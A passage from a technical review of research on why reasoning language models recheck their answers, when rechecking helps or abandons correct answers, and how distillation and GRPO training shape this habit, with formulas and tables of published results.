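The researchers did this with six datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, the checkpoint recovered at least once. One 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, about 5 percent of the way through pretraining, followed "Wait," with "we forgot the cow!" and a new answer. So models learn early what kind of text follows "wait". Because the researchers supplied the word, the test doesn't show how often a pretrained model would write it unprompted.

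They also compared three endings on a set of grade-school word problems: no added text, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy after "Wait," was a mixture of the other two:

$$a_{\text{wait}} = e \cdot a_{\text{mistake}} + (1 - e) \cdot a_{\text{none}}$$

Here $e$ is the share of continuations after "Wait," that openly acknowledged an error, $a_{\text{mistake}}$ is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and $a_{\text{none}}$ is the share of problems solved with no added text and no acknowledgement. When a checkpoint acknowledged an error after "Wait,", it did about as well as it did after "Wait, I made a mistake", but adding "Wait," made no difference when it didn't acknowledge one.

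This is a little worrying for models that have learned to write "wait" after correct answers. Every solution in the test contained an error, so acknowledging one was always appropriate. After a correct solution, the same response would make the model look for a mistake that isn't there. The study didn't measure how often a pretrained model would then abandon the right answer.

Acknowledging errors also improved more consistently with pretraining than correcting them did. When checkpoints continued from their own wrong solutions to grade-school problems, the rate at which they acknowledged an error had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of pretraining compute, while their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.26. The gap was similar on most of the other datasets. This is partly because the tests used only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had previously got wrong, so correct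 answers were hard to reach. Still, a model can evidently learn to write that it made a mistake well before it can fix one.

The survey by Hu and colleagues cites a finding that pretrained models already seem to contain internal directions that control backtracking, and that later training mostly changes how the models use them.

Reinforcement learning can amplify patterns like these. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters themselves, so they knew what was in the training data, which included up to three sets of solved mathematics problems. Two sets had solutions in code and one had solutions in ordinary language, each with a recognisable format. They then applied reinforcement learning with an outcome reward on grade-school problems. Within one pass through those problems, nearly all of the 150-million-parameter model's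 answers had switched to a single format.

This was usually the format that had given the most accurate answers after pretraining, but not always. When the researchers doubled the amount of one dataset in the pretraining mix, the model settled on that dataset's format even though another was more accurate at the start, and its final accuracy was lower than with the original mix. In a different run, reinforcement learning made the model consistent about which quotation marks it put around comments in its code, which doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

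Reinforcement learning could similarly spread a checking phrase that was common in pretraining, even if the phrase isn't useful. This is only an analogy, because Zhao and colleagues tracked formats rather than checking phrases, and their models were smaller than most reasoning models. But it fits with R1-Zero, whose use of "wait" rose without any distillation, so dropping distillation may not remove the habit.

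### How closely students match their teachers

If students learn rechecking by imitation, they should recheck about as much as their teachers. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns each trace into a tree of partial solutions and records how the model moves around it. It measures how many moves go back to verify an earlier step, and what share of the solution attempts come after the first correct one. Distilled models were close to their teachers on both measures. The second measure ignores how the trace ends, so it can't distinguish redundant reasoning from abandoning a correct answer.

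The data from Kang and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. Their eight models include DeepSeek-R1-0528, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on its traces, and Qwen3-8B, which is the same size and from the same family but was trained differently. "Gain" in the table is final accuracy minus first-candidate accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Candidates per trace: teacher | Student | Qwen3-8B | Gain: teacher | Student |
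|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.65 | 3.55 | 4.27 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.96 | 3.17 | 3.72 | +0.4 | +2.6 |
| AMC | 5.03 | 4.57 | 5.77 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 4.85 | 4.74 | 6.10 | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| MATH-500 | 6.34 | 6.32 | 6.94 | +3.2 | +2.6 |

On all five benchmarks, the student's number of candidates is closer to its teacher's than Qwen3-8B's is. This is good evidence that the amount of rechecking comes from the teacher's traces, though from only one pair of models. But two older students, both trained on the original R1's traces, stated 2.5 and 4.5 candidates per trace on MATH-500. One was a Qwen model and the other a Llama model, so the starting model must matter too.

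Averaged over the benchmarks, rechecking raised the teacher's accuracy by 1.5 points and the student's by 1.6. But the student had many more errors to fix, since 20.2 percent of its first candidates were wrong, compared with 10.9 percent of the teacher's. So the student either corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers or lost more of its right ones. Its larger net loss on AMC is slight evidence for the second explanation, but the difference is only about five traces.

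Students recheck about as much as their teachers, but no published study seems to compare how often the two abandon correct answers, so we can't say whether students recheck as safely.

Student models may copy the surface of a teacher's reasoning better than the processing behind it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) uses representational similarity analysis, which compares which items two systems treat as alike or different. Distilled models had an average correlation of 0.32 with their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, down from 0.39 before distillation. The drop was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), but deeper imitation should have raised the correlation.

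A teacher that writes very short traces can produce a weaker student. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two Qwen3-8B teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned under a length penalty to write much shorter traces. That teacher's student scored 56.9 percent, while the other teacher's student scored 59.0 percent. According to the paper, the lower-scoring student copied its teacher's brevity and skipped steps that it needed, as a smaller model, to get the right answer.

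Further training does not reliably remove the habits a model learned through distillation, either. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) measures how far through a trace the correct answer first appears, so a model that stopped soon after finding the answer would score close to 1. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model given additional reinforcement learning, did not score substantially better than an ordinary distilled model of the same size.

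### Extra text or wrong revisions

There is strong evidence that copying example traces produces extra rechecking, but much weaker evidence that it produces wrong revisions, and the results of one experiment suggest that it doesn't.

Kang and colleagues collected two Qwen3-8B traces for each of about 6,000 problems, one in which a recheck corrected a wrong answer and one in which every candidate answer was right, so the rechecks only confirmed the answer. They mixed the two kinds in five proportions, from 0% to 100% corrective, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each mix.

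Students that had seen only confirmations corrected themselves about as often as those that had seen corrections. After a wrong candidate, the next candidate was right 5.0 percent of the time for the Llama student that had seen no corrections, and 5.3 percent for the one that had seen a correction in every trace. For the Qwen students, the figures were 4.1 and 3.6 percent. Although students copy the teacher's phrases, whether they change an answer therefore seems to depend more on their own working, or on habits from before fine-tuning, than on how often the teacher changed its answers.

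Suppressing "wait" while a model is running gives weaker evidence in the same direction. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports shorter outputs and no significant loss of accuracy. If the suppressed words had often led to wrong revisions, accuracy should have gone up. But the method targets rechecks that reaffirm an answer, so it would mostly not affect the ones that replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

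Copying could still cause abandonment by giving the model more chances to go wrong. Suppose each recheck of a right answer has a 1 percent chance of overturning it for good. A model that rechecks once loses 1 percent of its right answers, and one that rechecks six times loses nearly 6 percent. This probably overstates the danger, because the risk is concentrated in a few problems, and because the students that Kang and colleagues trained on six candidates gained slightly more from rechecking overall than those trained on one. On this account, the copied "wait" leads to a recheck, and the right answer is lost only if that recheck fails. A student that checked reliably could therefore copy "wait" with little harm beyond the extra tokens.

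The corrective-trace experiment could test this more directly. The published results for those ten students show only how often they changed a wrong answer to a right one. If fine-tuning on corrections teaches a student to revise indiscriminately, students trained on a larger share of corrective traces should also change right answers to wrong ones more often. Kang and colleagues' method for extracting candidate answers can already count these changes.

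## Weak ability to check one's own answers

A copied "wait" lowers accuracy only if the recheck after it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Whether rechecking raises accuracy overall depends on how often the model corrects wrong answers, how often it overturns right ones, and how many of its answers were right to begin with.

### When a recheck helps

Let $p$ be the probability that the current answer is right, $c$ the probability that a recheck repairs a wrong answer, and $f$ the probability that it overturns a right one. A recheck then changes accuracy by

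$$(1-p)c - pf$$

The change is zero when $p$ equals

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+f}$$

Rechecking raises expected accuracy when $p$ is below this break-even value and lowers it when $p$ is above. With illustrative values of $c = 0.10$ and $f = 0.02$, the break-even is 0.83. The table shows what one recheck would do to 100 answers.

| Share right before the recheck | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Net change |
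|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 | 0.6 | +6.4 |
| 83% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.9 | −1.4 |

The model checks equally well in all three rows, so a loss of accuracy on easy problems doesn't prove that its checking is worse there. (A model could also learn to recheck on hard training problems, where it helps, and then lose accuracy by rechecking easier ones in use; see a later section.) Rechecking changes some right answers to wrong ones in every row, including the first, where it clearly helps overall.

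Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the condition for a gain as

$$c > \frac{p}{1-p} f$$

The multiplier on $f$ is 3 when 75 percent of answers are right and 19 when 95 percent are. At 95 percent, a model that overturns more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy overall, even if it corrects every wrong one. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already defined both rates, with $1-f$ as the "confidence level" and $c$ as the "critique score".

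As a baseline, a model with no ability to check its answer could solve the problem again and adopt the new answer. If the second attempt is right with probability $s$ regardless of the first, then $c = s$ and $f = 1-s$, so the break-even is $s$. If both attempts are right 80 percent of the time, 16 percent of traces go from wrong to right and another 16 percent go from right to wrong. Average accuracy stays the same, although the model abandons a fifth of its right answers. To do better, it has to compare the two attempts and find out which one contains the mistake.

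Models often recheck several times. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) works out what happens to a single question if the two rates stay constant. In the notation used here, the probability of a right answer after $t$ rechecks is

$$p_t = p^* + (1-c-f)^t (p_0 - p^*)$$

So the probability approaches the break-even value whether it starts above or below it. With the illustrative rates, ten rechecks would raise it from 30 to 68 percent, or lower it from 95 to 87 percent.

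When researchers make models keep thinking, accuracy can rise and then fall, which constant rates can't produce. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used a "Wait & Think More" procedure to lengthen traces. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped from 87.3 to 70.3 percent as the average trace grew from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens. The rates may get worse in long traces, or they may differ between problems, so that the model quickly corrects wrong answers to some and slowly abandons correct ones to others.

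### Measured repair and overturn rates

The best-known early evidence comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 grade-school mathematics problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. As Reitich points out, these totals don't determine both the rate at which GPT-4 overturned right answers, $f$, and the rate at which it repaired wrong ones. It had only nine wrong answers to repair, so it must have overturned between 8 and 17 right ones, which puts $f$ between 4.2 and 8.9 percent, while the repair rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

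In a second version of the test, Huang and colleagues used the answer key to keep GPT-4 from revising its correct answers. GPT-4 fixed four of its nine wrong answers, so it could evidently correct some mistakes when it didn't have to decide which answers needed fixing. But GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, and nine wrong answers is a very small sample.

The errors that more accurate models still make may also be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) prompted models to reflect on their answers for up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 repaired 68 percent of its errors, Claude 61 percent and DeepSeek only 20 percent. The paper attributes this to the types of error each model made. Calculation slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but 22 percent of DeepSeek's, and the paper argues that errors in logic or in setting up the problem are harder to fix by looking again. If reasoning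 models follow the same pattern, training that makes them more accurate would raise $p$ but lower $c$, which would also lower the break-even.

Most published figures for reasoning models checking their own traces give only one of the two rates, or the difference between them. The clearest estimate of $f$ comes from Zhou and colleagues, who forced the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model to answer and then let it continue. The model changed 3.6 percent of its correct forced answers to wrong ones. That figure covers everything it wrote after the forced answer, however many rechecks that included.

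The accuracy figures Kang and colleagues reported set a lower limit on the repair rate. The 8-billion-parameter student of R1-0528 got 20.2 percent of its first candidates wrong and gained 1.6 points from rechecking. Even if it never lost a right answer, it must have repaired at least 8 percent of the wrong ones. If it lost 3.6 percent of its right answers, as the smaller model did, it must have repaired about 22 percent of the wrong ones. The average gain also means that this model was, on the whole, below its break-even point.

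In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied checks of intermediate results as well as of answers. They split the traces of four reasoning models into steps and had GPT-5 identify and classify the rechecks. Between 85 and 95 percent of the rechecks were what they call confirmatory. A human annotator who read 1,000 reflective steps found 482 rechecks, and 54 of those (11 percent) corrected something.

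That 11 percent understates the repair rate $c$, because most of the results being checked were presumably right already. If 20 percent of them were wrong, the repair rate would be 56 percent, and if half were wrong, it would be 22 percent. The other 89 percent are not evidence that rechecks rarely overturn right results, because GPT-5 was instructed to put a recheck in the same class whether it confirmed a right result, missed a real error or introduced a new one.

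Long and colleagues also tested the models with rechecks suppressed. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, the researchers inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. Suppressing every recheck lowered average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, so rechecking helped all three on balance.

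Rechecking may have helped even where nearly every answer was right. On AMC problems, QwQ-32B's accuracy was 97.5 percent with rechecks and 93.75 percent without them. Rechecks can raise accuracy from 93.75 percent only if $c$ is more than 15 times $f$, so a real gain would mean the model checks its answers very well. But the difference is only six traces out of 160, and Qwen3-8B did very slightly better on the same problems with its rechecks suppressed.

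In a more selective version, the researchers suppressed a recheck only if more than 80 percent of the 30 most similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. Average accuracy changed by +0.5, +0.6 and −0.9 points. Removing the rechecks least likely to find an error made little difference to accuracy, which suggests most of them were wasteful but harmless.

A model can waste tokens rechecking correct work and still answer well, so such rechecking isn't evidence of poor checking. In *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge traces from the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. About 60 percent of its traces on MATH-500 problems repeatedly verified something that was already correct. They call this redundant reasoning self-doubt, but the model still got 92.4 percent of those problems right.

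They then prompted the model to check whether the question contained all the necessary information and to answer in as few tokens as possible. On a set of questions with very easy answers, accuracy rose from 72.9 to 89.6 percent, which they attribute mainly to fixing errors caused by overthinking. But the share of traces showing self-doubt on those questions fell only from 13.5 to 10.1 percent, so most of the 16.7-point gain must have come from something else the prompt changed.

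### How the checks go wrong

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that models gave at successive token limits. The researchers added "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop early, then forced it to answer at the limit. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter R1 model working on 60 AIME problems changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. On MATH-500, the crossover came at 2,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 8,000 for the hardest. The formula would predict that order, because a model passes its break-even point sooner on easy problems.

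However, the counts behind this can't be right as described. Each count is supposed to include every change from a given limit up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting limit rises. Instead, the number of changes from right to wrong grows from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000, where no further changes are possible. Accuracy also fell by only 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, which is about half a problem out of 60. The study therefore supports the general direction at most.

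The researchers read 80 traces in which the model had lost a correct answer. In 54 of them, it explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer. In one, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then suspected it had overcounted at the boundaries and changed its answer to 198. In another 16, it tried a second method and made a mistake carrying it out. The remaining 10 degenerated into repetition.

In the 54 cases, the model raised a false objection to its own work and did not detect the error in the objection. In the 16, it solved the problem again and chose the worse attempt. Caldarella and colleagues also report that the model lost correct answers more often through drifting logic or a changed reading of the image than through arithmetic errors. A model could therefore be able to verify a sum and still lose correct answers because it judges arguments poorly.

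### Handing the model a correct solution

A reliable checker should recognise a correct solution wherever it comes from. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested this on AIME 2024 with R1-distilled Llama (70 billion parameters), R1-distilled Qwen (7 billion) and DeepScaleR (1.5 billion).

1. Let the model write a full trace for a problem.
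2. Split the trace wherever "Wait" or "Alternatively" occurs.
3. Cut it after each piece in turn, and add the word "Alternatively" followed by the complete correct solution and answer, as if the model had written them.
4. Let the model continue with no further instructions.

The models often wrote thousands more tokens and frequently doubted or dropped the solution. On one problem, DeepScaleR almost always gave a wrong final answer even though the right one was in its trace. On another, a model accepted the right answer only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, writing that it might be correct given the time available. The researchers saw only two cases in which, after some point, a model consistently accepted the solution without writing much more.

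This is decent evidence that a correct argument in the trace doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. It doesn't give a value for $f$, because the paper reports no overall rate of rejection. The setup also differs from ordinary abandonment, where a model drops an answer after a derivation it was able to write itself. The models couldn't solve many of these problems, so they might have been unable to follow the solution, and it is often sensible for a model to doubt an unfamiliar argument on a problem it usually gets wrong. The word "Alternatively" also presents the solution as one more idea to consider.

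### Telling the model that it is wrong

Zhou and colleagues also tried the reverse, which should have exposed poor checking. They took points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 traces where the model gave the right answer when forced to answer, and inserted a false claim that it had made a mistake. At 96 points, they inserted only a statement that the answer was incorrect and that the model would redo the solution. At 90 of these points, they also tested a version that included a wrong answer. This was the model's most common wrong answer to that problem at 60 points, and the right answer plus one at the other 30.

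| Inserted text | Forced answer right | Full continuation right | Continuation right with nothing inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of a mistake | 91.7% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| False claim with a wrong answer | 32.2% | 93.6% | 94.4% |

With the second version, 32.2 percent of forced answers were right, and 64.4 percent repeated the wrong answer the researchers had just planted. But when the model could keep reasoning, 93.6 percent of continuations ended on the right answer and 5.0 percent on the planted one. The difference from the untouched traces was 0.8 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 3.6, so the hint may have done no lasting damage.

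Here the model recovered the right answer nearly every time, even though its own trace contained a false statement that the answer was wrong. An unneeded "wait, I made a mistake" doesn't seem to be enough to make this model abandon a right answer. This is relevant to the theory that models lose right answers because they have copied phrases of doubt.

This doesn't show that the model's checking is good in general, for two reasons. First, the points were sampled at random, and at most of them the model never loses the answer anyway, so the experiment doesn't show what a false correction does on the few problems that cause most of the abandonment. Second, the planted text included no reason for the new answer. In the invented trace about multiples of 4, the model rejects 10 on the grounds that it "added one by mistake", and a specific, plausible objection like that is probably harder to dismiss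 than a bare assertion.

Some of Reitich's results fit that explanation, though they involve ordinary language models. When a Llama 3.2 model solved 500 arithmetic problems after being shown worked solutions from a much less accurate Mistral model, it gave wrong answers to 114 (27 percent) of the 419 problems it had previously solved correctly. In another test, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When it also saw material from another model, it broke 100.

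### Whether the model has the information

A model that abandons a right answer might have no internal sign that the answer was right, or it might have one and fail to act on it. Researchers investigate this with *probes*, small classifiers used to predict things like whether an answer is correct from a model's internal activations. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang et al., 2025) is usually cited for the finding that these activations encode correctness.

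Zhou and colleagues trained their own probes to predict from a model's activations whether a trace would end correctly. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful trace above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored 0.747 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.735 for the 7-billion-parameter one, just below the target of 0.75 that the team had set in advance. Both scores are above chance, so the activations do carry some information about success.

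Some of that information may only reflect how hard the problem is. A probe that recognised easy problems would score well above 0.5 even if it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same problem, which is what a recheck has to do. The researchers also built an alarm that read the activations and was meant to stop a trace when its answer was getting worse. In the held-out traces, it missed both of the smaller model's cases of abandonment and one of the larger model's two, and it went off in 13 to 14 percent of the traces that would have kept their right answer. So these activations were not much help in spotting abandonment, at least with the methods they used.

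A small, informal study in 2026 examined what makes Qwen3-1.7B stop reasoning. It inserted the sentence in which the model gave its final answer earlier in the trace, but after the point from which the model was consistently right when forced to answer. In 94 percent of traces, the model's most likely next token was then the one that ends the reasoning. This dropped to 8 percent when the sentence contained a different number, and to 16 percent when the correct sentence was inserted before that point.

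Format alone evidently doesn't trigger the decision to stop. The model seems to compare the stated answer with a value it has already worked out, and to act on the result. But this only checks that the two agree, so if the model had worked out the wrong value, it would presumably accept a wrong answer and reject the right one. The study also used mostly grade-school problems that the model could solve. The comparison can't fully explain stopping, since Qwen3-8B typically states several candidate answers in a trace and continues after most of them.

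The evidence suggests that these models can check their answers reasonably well on most problems and badly on a few. On most problems, a model can derive the answer again, which is enough for it to keep that answer even after an explicit false correction. On the few where it often abandons a correct answer, it may have no reliable way to tell the right derivation from the wrong one, or it may have the information to do so and not use it. The remedy depends on which is true, because training a model to check better is most useful if it can't already tell the derivations apart.

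A probe could help test whether a model that abandoned a right answer had the information to recognize it as right. The probe would be trained to predict correctness on other problems, then applied to traces where a wrong answer replaced a right one, scoring each answer at the point where it appears. If the probe consistently scored the right answer higher, the model would have had the information but not used it. Similar scores would be weaker evidence that the model lacked the information, because the probe might have missed it. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison.

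## How rewards for the final answer alone encourage rechecking

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward should gradually teach a model not to abandon correct answers, because a trace that does so gets no reward. But the reward applies to the whole trace, so a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones may also learn to recheck both. There is fairly good evidence that outcome rewards increase rechecking in models that start out doing little of it, though they often shorten the traces of models already trained to reason. There is much weaker evidence that they make models abandon correct answers more often.

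### One advantage for the whole trace

*MulFeRL* (2026) works out which way GRPO moves a model when a group contains both right and wrong traces. If we ignore the limits on update size, the change is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{right}} \nabla \log \pi(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{wrong}} \nabla \log \pi(y)$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of right and wrong traces, and $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the direction that makes trace $y$ more likely. So training favours the average successful trace over the average failed one. In the group of four traces for the multiples-of-4 problem, the successful traces contain three rechecks and the failed ones contain one, which makes it look as if GRPO will increase rechecking.

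But the successful trace that stopped at 10 also has an advantage of +1, which makes stopping more likely. To see which effect is larger, suppose a model that has just stated an answer writes "wait" 60 percent of the time and stops 40 percent of the time. Suppose also that about half of its traces succeed, so the advantages are close to +1 and −1. A less expected choice produces a larger update. With an advantage of +1, each "wait" raises the score for "wait" by 0.4, and each stop lowers it by 0.6. With an advantage of −1, the signs reverse.

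| 100 traces that have reached | Rechecked | Rechecked and ended right | Stopped | Net push on "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer, and rechecks do no harm | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| The right answer, and rechecks lose some | 60 | 57 | 40 | −2.4 |
| A wrong answer, and rechecks repair some | 60 | 6 | 40 | +4.8 |

In the first row, the useless rechecks get undeserved credit, but so do the stops, and the two cancel exactly (60 × 0.4 = 40 × 0.6). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general proof that adding the same amount to the reward of every option at a given point doesn't change the average update. Once a trace has the right answer, stopping already earns the full reward, so an outcome reward can't on average favour rechecking at that point. Shared credit alone therefore doesn't explain why the habit grows.

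The last two rows suggest a better explanation. A model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones would learn to stop after the right ones and recheck the wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart learns to write "wait" more often after both, because the two pushes add up to +2.4. This is the break-even condition for a useful recheck, applied to training. If "wait" becomes 90 percent likely and each recheck is as reliable as before, the model repairs 9 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 6, but abandons 4.5 of every 100 right ones instead of 3. So accuracy and abandonment both rise, even though the reward penalised every abandonment during training.

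Chance can also make rechecking more common, because the cancellation holds only on average. If rechecking makes no difference to the result, a few lucky groups can increase it, and the reward won't reverse the increase. This may be why one model trained by Zhao and colleagues became consistent in its use of quotation marks during reinforcement learning, even though the quotation marks had no effect on whether its answers were right.

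Many groups may also provide no penalty for abandoning a correct answer. Suppose all 16 traces in a group reach the right answer and each has a 3.6 percent chance of abandoning it, the rate Zhou and colleagues measured for a small model that continued past a correct forced answer. Then 56 percent of such groups contain no abandonment. Their rewards are all equal, so they give GRPO no training signal about rechecking. The same is true if every trace abandons the answer, because all the rewards are then zero. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that many training problems still produced only zero rewards after a full pass of GRPO with Qwen2.5 models, though presumably the models couldn't solve most of these problems.

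Abandoning a correct answer also reduces the credit for the reasoning that found it. In the group of four, three traces derive 10, with advantages of +1, +1 and −1, so the derivation gets a total of +1. If the third had stopped at 10, each of the three would have had an advantage of +0.58, for a total of +1.73. Training still makes the model more likely to write the derivation, but more slowly.

### A training run without distillation

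Wei and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base using GRPO, with rewards only for a correct answer and the right format. They did not fine-tune it on example traces, so it could not have copied its rechecking from a teacher during this run. In each trace, they marked the first sentence by which an extracted candidate answer was correct, then counted words related to checking before and after the mark.

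Both counts rose during training, as did accuracy on AIME 2024. The rise before the mark could reflect useful checking that helped the model find the answer. The rise after it is better evidence of redundant reasoning, but some of those checks may have been reasonable. Wei and colleagues point out that a correct answer can first appear in an unfinished calculation or as a provisional guess, and the model might have good reason to confirm it.

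They also counted how often each trace repeated its final answer after first stating it. Among traces for the same problem, successful ones repeated their answers more, and a slight difference was already present early in training. They argue that GRPO turns this small difference into a feedback loop, because rechecking is more common in successful traces and so shares their positive advantage, which makes it more common still.

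The difference could easily have another cause. A trace that has settled on an answer will naturally repeat it, while one that moves between answers has less opportunity to repeat the last. The invented trace that goes from 10 to 9 would count as having no repeats, even though rechecking made its answer wrong, while a successful trace that confirms 10 three times would have three. The measure therefore partly reflects whether a trace settled on an answer, and traces that did are probably more often right.

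Even a real difference wouldn't prove a feedback loop. Successful traces that stop share the same advantage as those that recheck, so a feedback loop depends on whether rechecking improves the result from a given point. Wei and colleagues acknowledge part of this, describing their analysis as a simplified approximation and saying that training need not reinforce everything written after the answer.

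Their run is still good evidence that an outcome reward can increase checking without distillation. But the evidence comes from one model with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't report how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger model. They gave the same 500 mathematics questions to R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model it came from. The pretrained model already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and R1-Zero reflected on its work more often. But R1-Zero's answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it reflected. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have amplified a habit from pretraining, and some of the extra reflection may have been useless.

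### When the same reward shortens traces

Models that have already learned to reason at length often write less after further training with GRPO. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* used plain GRPO as a baseline for its own method and reports these changes:

| Model | Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
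| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | MATH-500 | 4,882 | 3,907 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 12,300 | 8,767 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | AIME 2024 | 11,305 | 8,424 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 5,640 | 4,470 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 15,920 | 10,573 | 73.2 | 72.8 |

Wei and colleagues found a smaller effect when they applied GRPO to three Qwen3 reasoning models. On average across five benchmarks, the models' reasoning became 2 to 9 percent shorter, and their accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

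This makes sense if the reward mainly favours rechecking where it helps. A pretrained model that rarely checks its work can correct more answers by checking more often, whereas a distilled model that already confirms its answers several times has less to gain. Each extra recheck also risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

The limit on trace length during training may also shorten traces. A trace that reaches the limit before answering scores 0, so the limit penalizes very long traces even though the reward has no explicit length term. Both studies trained Qwen3-8B, but its AIME 2024 traces shrank by 34 percent in one and 1.5 percent in the other, so the training settings evidently matter a lot.

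As with early stopping, shorter traces don't show that the model abandons fewer correct answers.

### Dividing by trace length

The cancellation in the first table also assumes that every token of a trace counts equally whatever the trace's length. But GRPO's original form averages over the tokens of each trace, so each token of trace $i$ has the weight

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens. In a group where half the traces are right, the weights would be:

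| Trace | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Right, long | 4,000 | +1 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong, short | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 4,000 | −1 | −0.00025 |

Dividing by a trace's length favours short traces when the answer is right, because each token gets stronger encouragement, and long traces when the answer is wrong, because each token gets a weaker penalty.

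Suppose that in the long wrong trace, the model reached the right answer after 1,000 tokens, then spent another 3,000 rechecking it and ended up rejecting it. Each token of that rechecking gets a quarter of the penalty that a token in the short wrong trace gets. If the model had kept rechecking until 16,000 tokens, each token would have gotten only a sixteenth. So the longer the model rechecks before abandoning a right answer, the smaller the penalty per token.

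Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, on the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B. With ordinary GRPO, traces kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were substantially shorter. But it removes both the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Shorter wrong answers also don't show that abandonment fell, since many wrong traces never reach the right answer.

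*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right responses. This is also consistent with the idea that wrong responses drive the growth in length.

The division may matter less in GRPO than this suggests. According to a more recent paper, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), right and wrong traces usually contribute about equally to a GRPO update, so the overall effect on length is small. The advantages in a group add up to zero, which supports this. The bias could still lengthen traces on problems the model gets wrong while shortening them on problems it gets right.

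They found a larger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a related algorithm that limits updates for whole traces instead of single tokens. With the settings that developers commonly use, these limits discard more wrong traces than right ones. Right traces then dominate the update, and the division by length pulls the model towards short answers. When the researchers trained the same image-reasoning model with each algorithm, keeping everything else constant, its traces grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. (The reward in both runs also included a small penalty for traces close to the length limit.)

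Multiplying each trace's contribution by its length cancels the division that biases GSPO. With this change, traces became longer, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by up to 2.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.9 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. In the Dr. GRPO experiment, by contrast, removing the division had helped keep traces short. The division's effect on length seems to depend on whether right or wrong traces dominate the update.

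Developers may have this division in their code without knowing it. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO in early 2025 and found that all five divided by response length, although the published algorithm doesn't. The division is easy to change, so it's worth checking the training code for it before concluding that the reward is the cause.

### How much reasoning comes after the answer

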